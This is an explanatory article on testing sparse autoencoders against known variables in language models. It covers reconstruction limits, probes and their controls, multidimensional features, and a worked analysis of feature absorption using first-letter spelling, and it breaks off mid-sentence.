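# Known-variable tasks in language models as partial ground truth for sparse autoencoders

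## Why sparse autoencoders need known variables to be tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few parts drawn from a long list. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, hope that each part will stand for something a person can name, such as French text or the letter S at the start of a word. Nobody has a list of what a language model represents, so researchers can't check an SAE's parts against the right answers. Known-variable tasks partly solve this problem by using properties whose value anyone can look up for every test example, such as the first letter of a word, the profession in a short biography, or the country a city lies in. The tasks measure whether the SAE has one or a few parts that correspond to these properties.

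### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Its layers work in sequence, and for every token each layer computes lists of numbers, called activations, that depend on the text up to that point. Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model used in much SAE research, has 26 layers. Its residual stream, the vector that carries information from each layer to the next, holds 2,304 numbers per token. Anyone with a copy of the model can print these numbers, but the printout doesn't show which of them relate to France or to the letter S.

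Early interpretability work went neuron by neuron. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, whose output is one number, and some neurons do line up with recognisable concepts. Others looked hopeless: the best-known example, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition. A network has use for more concepts than it has neurons, and so, the story goes, it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and not as a neuron of its own. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than they have dimensions, and since any one passage involves only a few concepts, the overlaps do little harm. In symbols,

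$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is an activation vector of $d$ numbers, $f_j$ is the direction of the $j$-th feature, $a_j \geq 0$ is the strength with which that feature is present, and $M$, the number of features, is much larger than $d$. For any given input almost all the $a_j$ are zero. The value of one neuron is one coordinate of this sum, and every feature whose direction has a component along that coordinate moves it. Hence cats and cars.

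Researchers again disagree about how much individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples of such mixing. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function (a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles). Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also report one dominant function for most neurons, but acknowledge that some are polysemantic. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after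 all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that even if researchers can understand some of what a neuron does, a complete picture will be hard to guarantee. If Cammarata is right, the case for using SAEs weakens, but anyone who does use them should still test them to show that adding a second network helps explain the first.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to recover the terms of the sum from $x$ alone, without anyone supplying the directions. Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, offered the resulting units as a "more monosemantic unit of analysis" than neurons. The basic design consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss for training them:

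$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, adds an offset vector $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result $z$ is a list of $n$ activations, one for each unit of the SAE. These units are called latents, and $n$ is the SAE's width. The decoder multiplies $z$ by a matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ with $d$ rows and $n$ columns and adds an offset vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Whenever that latent fires, it adds its direction, scaled by $z_i$, to the reconstruction.

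In the loss, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the $d$ coordinates, and $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the latent activations (none is negative), which is small when few latents fire. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this sparsity penalty relative to the error. Training also keeps the decoder columns at a fixed length, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and stretching the columns. Without the penalty, an SAE with two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative, could copy $x$ exactly, and its latents would be no easier to interpret than the original coordinates. Newer designs such as TopK drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latent activations. For any of these designs, researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on an input, so a lower L0 means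 a sparser SAE. L0 is typically between 20 and 200, in SAEs with thousands to tens of thousands of latents.

Papers often use "feature" for both the units of an SAE and what the language model represents. The two need separate names because the question is whether they match. A feature is something the language model represents, whether or not any SAE recovers it. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and may correspond to one feature, a mixture of several, a fragment of one, or nothing of interest.

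### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Most work on improving SAEs has judged them by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows the flaw in this measure with an extreme case, an SAE of unlimited width with one active latent per input, which could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still explain nothing. Such an SAE could give every activation vector in the data its own latent, with a decoder direction pointing exactly along that vector. The error would be zero and the L0 only 1. But the dictionary would be a lookup table, in which two sentences about France would have no latent in common to show that they share a subject.

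An SAE too narrow to be a complete lookup table can still give wrong answers, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, added together about 20 of them at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly the right width and L0. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a guess at the average. When every feature occurred equally often, an SAE of the popular BatchTopK design reached about 0.67, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent close to them (a cosine similarity above 0.8). Surprisingly, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, which the paper attributes to its stricter limit on activity. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real text, all four designs tested reached about 0.71.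 Three of them recovered 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, and nearly all the recovered features were the most frequent ones. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so an SAE can miss thousands of them with almost no increase in that error.

On a real language model, the same researchers held parts of the SAE at or near random values throughout training, and explained variance fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. A dictionary can apparently achieve much of its reconstruction score while hardly learning its directions. Optimizing for sparsity can even cause a fault known as feature absorption. If a latent for "pig" also carries the "mammal" direction, the mammal latent can stay inactive on pigs, which saves one activation.

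### How much researchers know in advance

A better test needs known variables to compare the latents with. How much we know about the variables depends on where the activations come from, and the settings where we know the most are the least like a working language model.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates synthetic activations from 16,384 features, some of which occur together and some of which form hierarchies. Because researchers create these features, they can compare each latent both with the true directions and with the record of when each feature was present. They cannot know whether a language model's features are organized in the same way. The number of features, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy are all guesses, and the paper also warns of "unknown unknowns", phenomena in real networks that nobody has thought to simulate. The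 benchmark is also an easy case, since every feature is a linear direction by construction. An SAE that fails on it is therefore unlikely to work on a language model, but success on it doesn't show that an SAE will work on one.

Board games provide a somewhat more realistic test. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) studied small language models trained only on lists of chess or Othello moves. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The rules determine the position after every move, so researchers can compute properties such as "there is a knight on f3" exactly. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 such properties. The paper's coverage score measures how well the best latent for each property detects it, averaged over all properties. Its board reconstruction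 score measures how much of the whole position can be recovered from latents that are almost never wrong when they fire.

This setting is more realistic because training, not the experimenter, produced the representations. But knowing the board completely does not tell researchers how the model encodes it, or whether it encodes a particular property at all. Legal play and earlier probing studies make it likely that the model tracks the position, but this is an inference. The catalogue also reflects the researchers' own ideas about chess, as the paper concedes, and a latent for a pattern outside it would receive no credit. Chess also differs from language, and Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, object that results from such a narrow domain may not carry over to realistic models and tasks.

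With a language model trained on ordinary text, researchers know only the variables they choose to label, such as first letters from a dictionary, professions from a collection of biographies, or countries from an atlas. These labels describe the input and cover only a small part of what the model has learned, so most of the SAE's latents go unexamined. Such tests do, however, use the kind of model people want to understand. Venhoff and colleagues try to get more out of the labels by computing a feature direction for each value of a labelled attribute. They treat the resulting supervised dictionary as an approximate ground truth for SAEs on that task.

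Without labels, a test can use any text, but it has no right answers to check the SAE against. Researchers can still count active latents. They can also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ inside the model and measure how much its predictions worsen, a measure called loss recovered. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of each latent from examples that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. Accurate predictions show that the latent can be described, but not that the model being studied uses the described concept. The method also cannot detect a feature for which the SAE has no latent.

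### Four operations and one suite

Known-variable tests on language models use two simple tools, linear probes and ablation. A linear probe is a classifier trained with labels to detect a property from activations. It computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts that the property is present when the result is above zero, so the weights $w$ give a direction along which the property shows. Ablating a latent means setting its activation to zero, which removes its contribution to $\hat{x}$, and measuring what changes downstream.

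Researchers have built four kinds of test from these tools. Spelling checks look for words whose first letter a probe can read from the model's activations even though the latents that normally signal that letter do not. Probing trains a classifier on a handful of latents, often just one, to test whether they are enough to detect a labelled concept. Removal ablates the latents most related to one concept, such as gender, and measures whether a classifier stops relying on that concept but still relies on others, such as profession. Attribute change copies some of the latent values for "Tokyo" into "Paris", and succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that its inhabitants speak French.

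SAEBench includes all four. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released a first version that December in a blog post also titled *SAEBench*, which acknowledged that the field did not know how to measure how good an SAE is. The full version followed in March 2025. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls it the de facto standard, though the audit is otherwise critical. Five of SAEBench's eight metrics depend on known variables: feature absorption (the spelling check), sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation (both removal tests), and RAVEL, which changes attributes. Loss recovered and automated interpretability need no labels. The eighth, unlearning, suppresses latents tied to hazardous biology and checks that the model does worse on questions about it but no worse on unrelated subjects.

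More than 200 SAEs were released with the metrics. They cover seven designs, in widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, for one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Comparing them on equal terms showed that better reconstruction often does not go with better scores on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, are trained to reconstruct the activation from each of several nested blocks of latents alone. They reconstruct somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but on Gemma-2-2B, at the largest width and an L0 between 40 and 200, they scored best on five of the eight metrics, all five of which are known-variable tests.

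The pattern changed on Pythia-160M, where the Matryoshka advantage in spurious correlation removal disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the language model rather than the SAEs, because a small model probably represents spelling, professions and demographic categories only weakly. If the model does not represent the profession described in a biography, no SAE could have a latent for it, even if the biography is labeled accurately.

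## From a label to a reference inside the model

A correct label on a nurse's biography is therefore only a start. Before researchers can fault an SAE for lacking a nurse latent, they have to show that the model's activations carry the information, that the model uses it, and that it forms a single feature. Calling a concept "known" can therefore mean any of four things:

| Claim | What it means for "nurse" | What supports it |
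|---|---|---|
| The label is correct | The person described is a nurse | Checking labels against the texts |
| The property is decodable | A simple classifier can pick out nurses from the activations | Testing a probe on new texts |
| The model uses it | Changing the part of the activation that carries "nurse" changes the output to match | Intervening on the activations |
| It is one feature | A single direction is active for nurses and for nobody else | Comparing one direction with several, and looking for subgroups |

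Each claim can hold while the next one fails. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny language models on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])", where the rules determine every relevant variable. One of these is depth, the number of brackets still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe could estimate depth from the activations (the correlation was about 0.67), but erasing the directions it relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy. The models found the matching bracket through attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. Blocking the link to that bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. Further experiments showed that the depth and distance directions do help determine where the attention goes, so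 whether a property counts as unused also depends on where one intervenes.

### Building the reference step by step

Researchers begin by choosing examples, and the negative examples need the most thought. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a search for a model's "politician" feature. If the dataset contains only people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will look like a politician neuron, and if the negatives are random words, so will a neuron that responds to any person. A good set of negatives therefore includes both other people and other political text. A neuron can still score well despite responding to other kinds of text if those kinds are rare. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, but more than half of its activations were on section headings, which are so rare in a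 random sample of negatives that they barely affected the score.

The next step is to divide the examples into a training set and a test set, ideally with no word or person in both, and to train a linear probe. A common choice is logistic regression, which turns the probe's weighted sum into a probability that the property is present:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make this probability high for positive examples and low for negative ones. On the test set, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of actual positives that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

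$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the probe does no better than guessing from the label frequencies, researchers drop the property, because they have no evidence that the activations encode it. The model may still encode it at another layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

For the properties that remain, researchers intervene along the probe direction $u = w/\lVert w\rVert$. To erase a property, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

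$$x' = x - (u\cdot x)\,u$$

To strengthen it, they add a multiple of $u$ instead. They then run the rest of the model from $x'$ and compare the output with the original output and with the output after an equally large change in a random direction. For example, adding the direction for "France" to the activation for a Japanese city should make the model more likely to place that city in France.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) treat this kind of validation as a prerequisite for judging any SAE. They first checked that features computed from their chosen labels could reproduce and edit the language model's behaviour on the task. Intervention is needed even when a latent is similar to a probe direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe for truthfulness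 into SAE latents and found that the latents best aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

### What a good probe may have learned

A probe is itself a trained model. It may use the activations only to identify the current word, and learn the right answer for each word from the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this could go in ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. These tags have no linguistic content, and a probe can learn them only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined

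$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the more powerful probe could have reached most of its score by memorizing. Selectivity also complicates the choice of layer. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity, at 31.4 points, perhaps because word identity is easier to extract from the first.

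First letters are especially open to this problem because, like a control tag, a word's first letter stays the same in every context. A probe tested on words from its training set could have memorized the answers. Memorization does no better than chance on new words, so a probe that can still find their first letters must be using some pattern that different words share.

A control has to match the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will yield the answer when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and finds that all 50 of its main probes beat this control.

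*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a probe's success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones, although another experiment in the paper had suggested that this probe was the most selective. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it does not show that the property is missing. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Even if that is right, the model may not use the property.

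### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing the property and measuring what the model could no longer do. Erasing one probe direction may not be enough, because other directions can carry the same information. So they trained a probe, erased the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, could still predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

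Parts of speech passed the test. A probe detected 12 broad classes with 92% accuracy, and removing this information cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, compared with 90% for the random control. Phrase boundaries failed because removing them left word prediction accuracy at 94%, even though probes detected the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, well above the 59% achievable by guessing. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced word prediction accuracy.

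These results apply to BERT's final layer when the input includes the word to be predicted. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase boundaries did slightly more harm than the random control, and removing them from the middle layers had a larger effect. So an SAE trained on the final layer might lack a latent for phrase boundaries without missing anything BERT needs there, but the same gap could matter in a middle layer.

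The method can also remove too much. To eliminate grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to erase 738 directions, which reduced word-prediction accuracy to 7%. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12%, so most of the damage may have had little to do with grammar. Giving BERT the correct grammatical labels and retraining its output layer restored accuracy only to 74%, which suggests the erasure had also removed other information. The method can remove too little as well, because the model may still encode the property nonlinearly.

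### One label, several features

Even a property that the model uses may not be a single feature. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, a model might have one unit for all athletes, or separate units for football players, basketball players and so on. If the units are separate, any single one misses most athletes, but a few together detect nearly all of them. One can recognize such a union because only one unit is active for each person. By contrast, the model may represent a combination such as "living female soccer player" through separate units for being alive, being female and playing soccer, all active at once. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a union inside an SAE, made up of separate latents for upper- and lower-case "L".

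Precision and recall help diagnose a mismatch between a unit and its label. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the label is "French". Low precision with high recall suggests that the unit represents something broader, or has several unrelated meanings. A unit's name can also mislead. When Gurnee and colleagues examined their athlete neurons on more text, most responded to anything connected with a sport, and the "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

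Splitting of this kind appears to be common. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied features for known concepts such as sentiment and verb tense. Each concept was spread over many features, although most features responded to only one concept. A test that counts only the best latent would therefore understate how much of the concept the SAE had captured.

### Variables that need more than one dimension

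Other variables don't fit along a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature to be a point in several dimensions. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift separates its coordinates into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that do not occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. An irreducible feature cannot be separated in either way. By grouping similar SAE latents, they found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange weekdays and months around circles in calendar order. If $\alpha$ runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, each day lies near

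$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

On an ideal circle, a latent pointing towards Wednesday would receive an input of 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and a negative number for the other four days. With a threshold between 0.62 and 1, it would detect Wednesday perfectly. It would not distinguish Tuesday from Thursday, and the SAE would need several latents to reconstruct the circle.

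To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced Monday's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

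The later paper *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the circle in Llama-3.1-8B holds the input month, but the calculation happens elsewhere. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

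The spaces between days do not seem to mean anything either. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times shift the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", cause similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02. Seven yes-or-no labels may therefore be a better reference for weekdays than a continuous angle, even though the days form a circle.

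SAEs tend to cover such structures in pieces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found many overlapping latents, each active on part of a structure. For calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit, so they fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Together, the latents preserved the arrangement of the years, but a search for one latent per year would have found little.

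### No privileged width

The pieces also depend on the SAE's width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) present evidence suggesting that no width gives a canonical decomposition, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some of these latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured. Others improved it because they added information the smaller SAE had missed. For instance, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 latents had no similar latent.

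A second SAE was trained on the decoder directions of the first to see whether latents can be divided further. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions. Also, being able to split a direction into parts doesn't show that the language model builds its representation of Einstein from them.

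Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why larger SAEs combine concepts. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both reconstruct the input equally well, but the sparsity penalty is lower with nine latents because fewer are active at once.

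Which SAE looks better then depends on the label. Suppose all nine combinations are equally common and the label is "blue". The small SAE has a perfect latent for it, with an F1 of 1. If the best latent in the large SAE fires only on blue squares, it has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. If the label is "blue square", the F1 scores are reversed. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing an SAE width to suit the task. A known-variable score therefore measures how well an SAE matches the chosen labels at their level of detail.

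### One low score, three causes

We can learn little from a low score alone, as an invented example shows. A test set contains 400 biographies, 100 of them of scientists. The SAE's best latent for "scientist" fires on 60 biographies, 40 of them of scientists, so its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is 0.50. That F1 is poor, since a latent that fired on every biography would score 0.40.

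The model may have a single scientist feature that the SAE failed to learn. The best available latent might then respond to universities, so it misses scientists in industry and fires on historians. Or the label may not match the model's features. The model might represent chemists, physicists and biologists separately, and the SAE might have a good latent for each. The chemist latent would then fire on 40 chemists and on 20 pharmacists, whom the dataset doesn't count as scientists. Finally, the model may have no concept of a scientist, only a feature for the word "laboratory", which appears in 40 of the scientists' biographies and 20 other biographies.

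| Cause | F1 of best latent | F1 of best three latents | F1 of probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE missed the feature | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| The label covers three features | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| The model lacks the property | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

A probe on the original activations shows whether the model lacks the property, provided the labels are correct. Wrong labels could lower the probe's score just as much, so someone should reread a sample of the biographies first. If the probe does well, adding latents separates the other two causes. The chemist, physicist and biologist latents together identify all 100 scientists, and each fires on different ones, which suggests that the label covers several features. If three latents barely help, a probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ shows whether the SAE has lost the information or spread it across many latents, as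 Bhalla and colleagues found with calendar years.

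## First-letter spelling and the latents that fail to fire

A latent can miss examples of its concept through feature absorption. For instance, a latent for words that begin with S may stay inactive on a few of them because latents with other meanings supply the S direction there. *A is for Absorption* named this failure and introduced a test for it based on first letters. First letters suit this test because a program can label every word in a model's vocabulary, and researchers can prompt the model to spell to check that it uses the information.

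### The spelling task

The researchers used words that are a single token for Gemma-2-2B and contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. Their prompt gives a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". Gemma-2-2B does this well for words of any length, although it gets worse at spelling whole words as they get longer.

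The researchers read the activations at the word itself, here "dog", rather than at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. They trained 26 linear probes, one for each letter, on 80% of the words and kept the other 20% for testing both the probes and the SAEs. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on every layer of the model. The main experiments covered all the residual stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, at many levels of sparsity.

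For each letter, the researchers chose the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to the probe direction (1 means the directions coincide, 0 that they are perpendicular). Usually one latent stood out, sometimes two or three. Choosing instead the latent that worked best as a classifier on its own gave nearly identical results, so a poor choice of latent can't explain the scores that followed.

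No SAE matched the probes. At low L0, the letter latents had high precision and low recall, so they rarely fired on a wrong word but missed many right ones. At high L0, they had low precision and high recall. The mean F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, but the best L0 varied by letter. Latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, while those for other letters did best at around 30–50.

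The letter latents do affect spelling. In a further experiment, the researchers set the latent for a word's real first letter to zero and set the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often made the model name the new letter. However, the effect varied between words, with the model's answer switching completely for some and not changing at all for others.

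### The case of "short"

In the layer-3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. When tested on a list of S words, it fired on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" as an S word, and the model can spell it, so the model has the first-letter information.

On "short", latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of that word, such as "short" and "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 would have.

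This overlap could be an accident that makes no difference to the model. To find out, the researchers ablated the active latents one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the right letter fell:

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

Here $g_l$ is the model's raw score for letter $l$ before it converts the scores to probabilities, and $y$ is the correct letter. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output, so that inserting the SAE did not by itself change the model's answer. Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while no other ablation lowered it by as much as 0.5.

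Latent 1085 presumably also carries the meaning of "short", so ablating it might have affected the model's answer for reasons unrelated to spelling. The researchers therefore removed the part of the latent's decoder direction that lies along the S probe and repeated the ablation, which then had no significant effect. The model's ability to identify S as the first letter of "short" had depended on the latent's small S component.

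Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which several narrower latents each cover part of a property. In a layer-0 SAE, for example, latent 7112 fires on words beginning with "l" and latent 7657 on words beginning with "L". Using both latents instead of one raises a classifier's F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. This split is harmless, because anyone who looks at examples of the two latents can see that they differ by case and can add them together to recover the letter. The exceptions to an absorbed latent follow no such rule. Someone who inspected latent 6510's strongest examples would see a clean S detector and have no reason to suspect that "short" was missing. *A is for Absorption* points out that this matters most when people want to rely on a latent to detect something, such as bias or deceptive behaviour.

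### Why sparsity favours absorption

The same researchers reproduced the fault in a toy model small enough to follow by hand. They defined four features as perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, each with a strength of 1 when present. One feature, the parent, occurred in 25% of inputs, and the other three occurred in 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on sums of these directions.

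When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made a single change, allowing one of the rarer features, the child, to occur only with the parent, though still in 5% of inputs. The word "short" has the same relationship to "starts with S", since it always starts with S but most S words are not "short". The parent's latent then stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's latent became the sum of the two features. The latents for the two unrelated features remained perfect.

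We can see why by counting the active latents for the pair:

| Input contains | Share of inputs | Active latents, no absorption | Active latents, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly. Training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so it favours the solution with 0.25 active latents, even though a person would prefer the other.

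The paper's proof turns this comparison into a continuous scale. Let $f_P$ be the parent's direction and $f_C$ the child's, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder and decoder directions are

$$e_P = f_P - \delta f_C, \qquad e_C = f_C$$

$$d_P = f_P, \qquad d_C = f_C + \delta f_P$$

If the input is $f_P$ alone, the parent's latent fires with strength 1 and the child's stays at 0, which reconstructs the input exactly. If the input is $f_P + f_C$, the parent's latent fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the child's with strength 1, and the reconstruction is

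$$(1-\delta)f_P + (f_C + \delta f_P) = f_P + f_C$$

The error is therefore zero for every $\delta$. If a share $q$ of inputs contain both features and a share $r$ only the parent, the average sparsity penalty, before multiplying by its weight $\lambda$, is

$$q(2-\delta) + r$$

In the toy model, $q$ is 0.05 and $r$ is 0.20, which gives $0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$. More absorption always lowers the loss as long as the child occurs at all.

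The proof compares only solutions of this one form, so it does not show that training must end at full absorption. It also lets the child's decoder direction grow to a length of $\sqrt{2}$, whereas SAE training normally keeps these directions at length 1. At length 1, the child's latent would have to fire with strength 1.41 under full absorption. Absorption would still reduce the penalty on inputs with both features, but from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1.

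Less regular versions of the toy model produced partial absorption. In one, the parent's strength varied across inputs. A single decoder direction can only add parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the SAE still needed the parent's latent to correct the parent's strength. With both features at strength 1, that latent fired at 0.22, compared with 1 when the parent occurred alone, and it switched off when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another version, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features, so exceptions to the hierarchy weaken absorption but do not eliminate it.

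Replacing the sparsity penalty with a fixed average number of active latents does not prevent absorption either. A BatchTopK SAE, which uses such a limit, absorbed the parent feature in a toy model with 12 features. When one latent represents two features, the SAE can activate another latent to reduce the reconstruction error elsewhere.

### Counting the absorbed words

To find out how common absorption is in SAEs trained on language models, the researchers needed to separate it from splitting and from plain failure. Their metric works letter by letter:

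1. They collect the letter's main latents, starting with the best one and adding another only if it raises the F1 of a classifier trained on them by more than 0.03. This step puts both "L" latents in the main set, so that splitting does not count as absorption.
2. They look for test words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is inactive.
3. For each of these words, they estimate how much ablating each active latent would lower $m$. They use integrated gradients, a method that approximates many ablations without running each one separately.
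4. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 to the probe and its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

The result is

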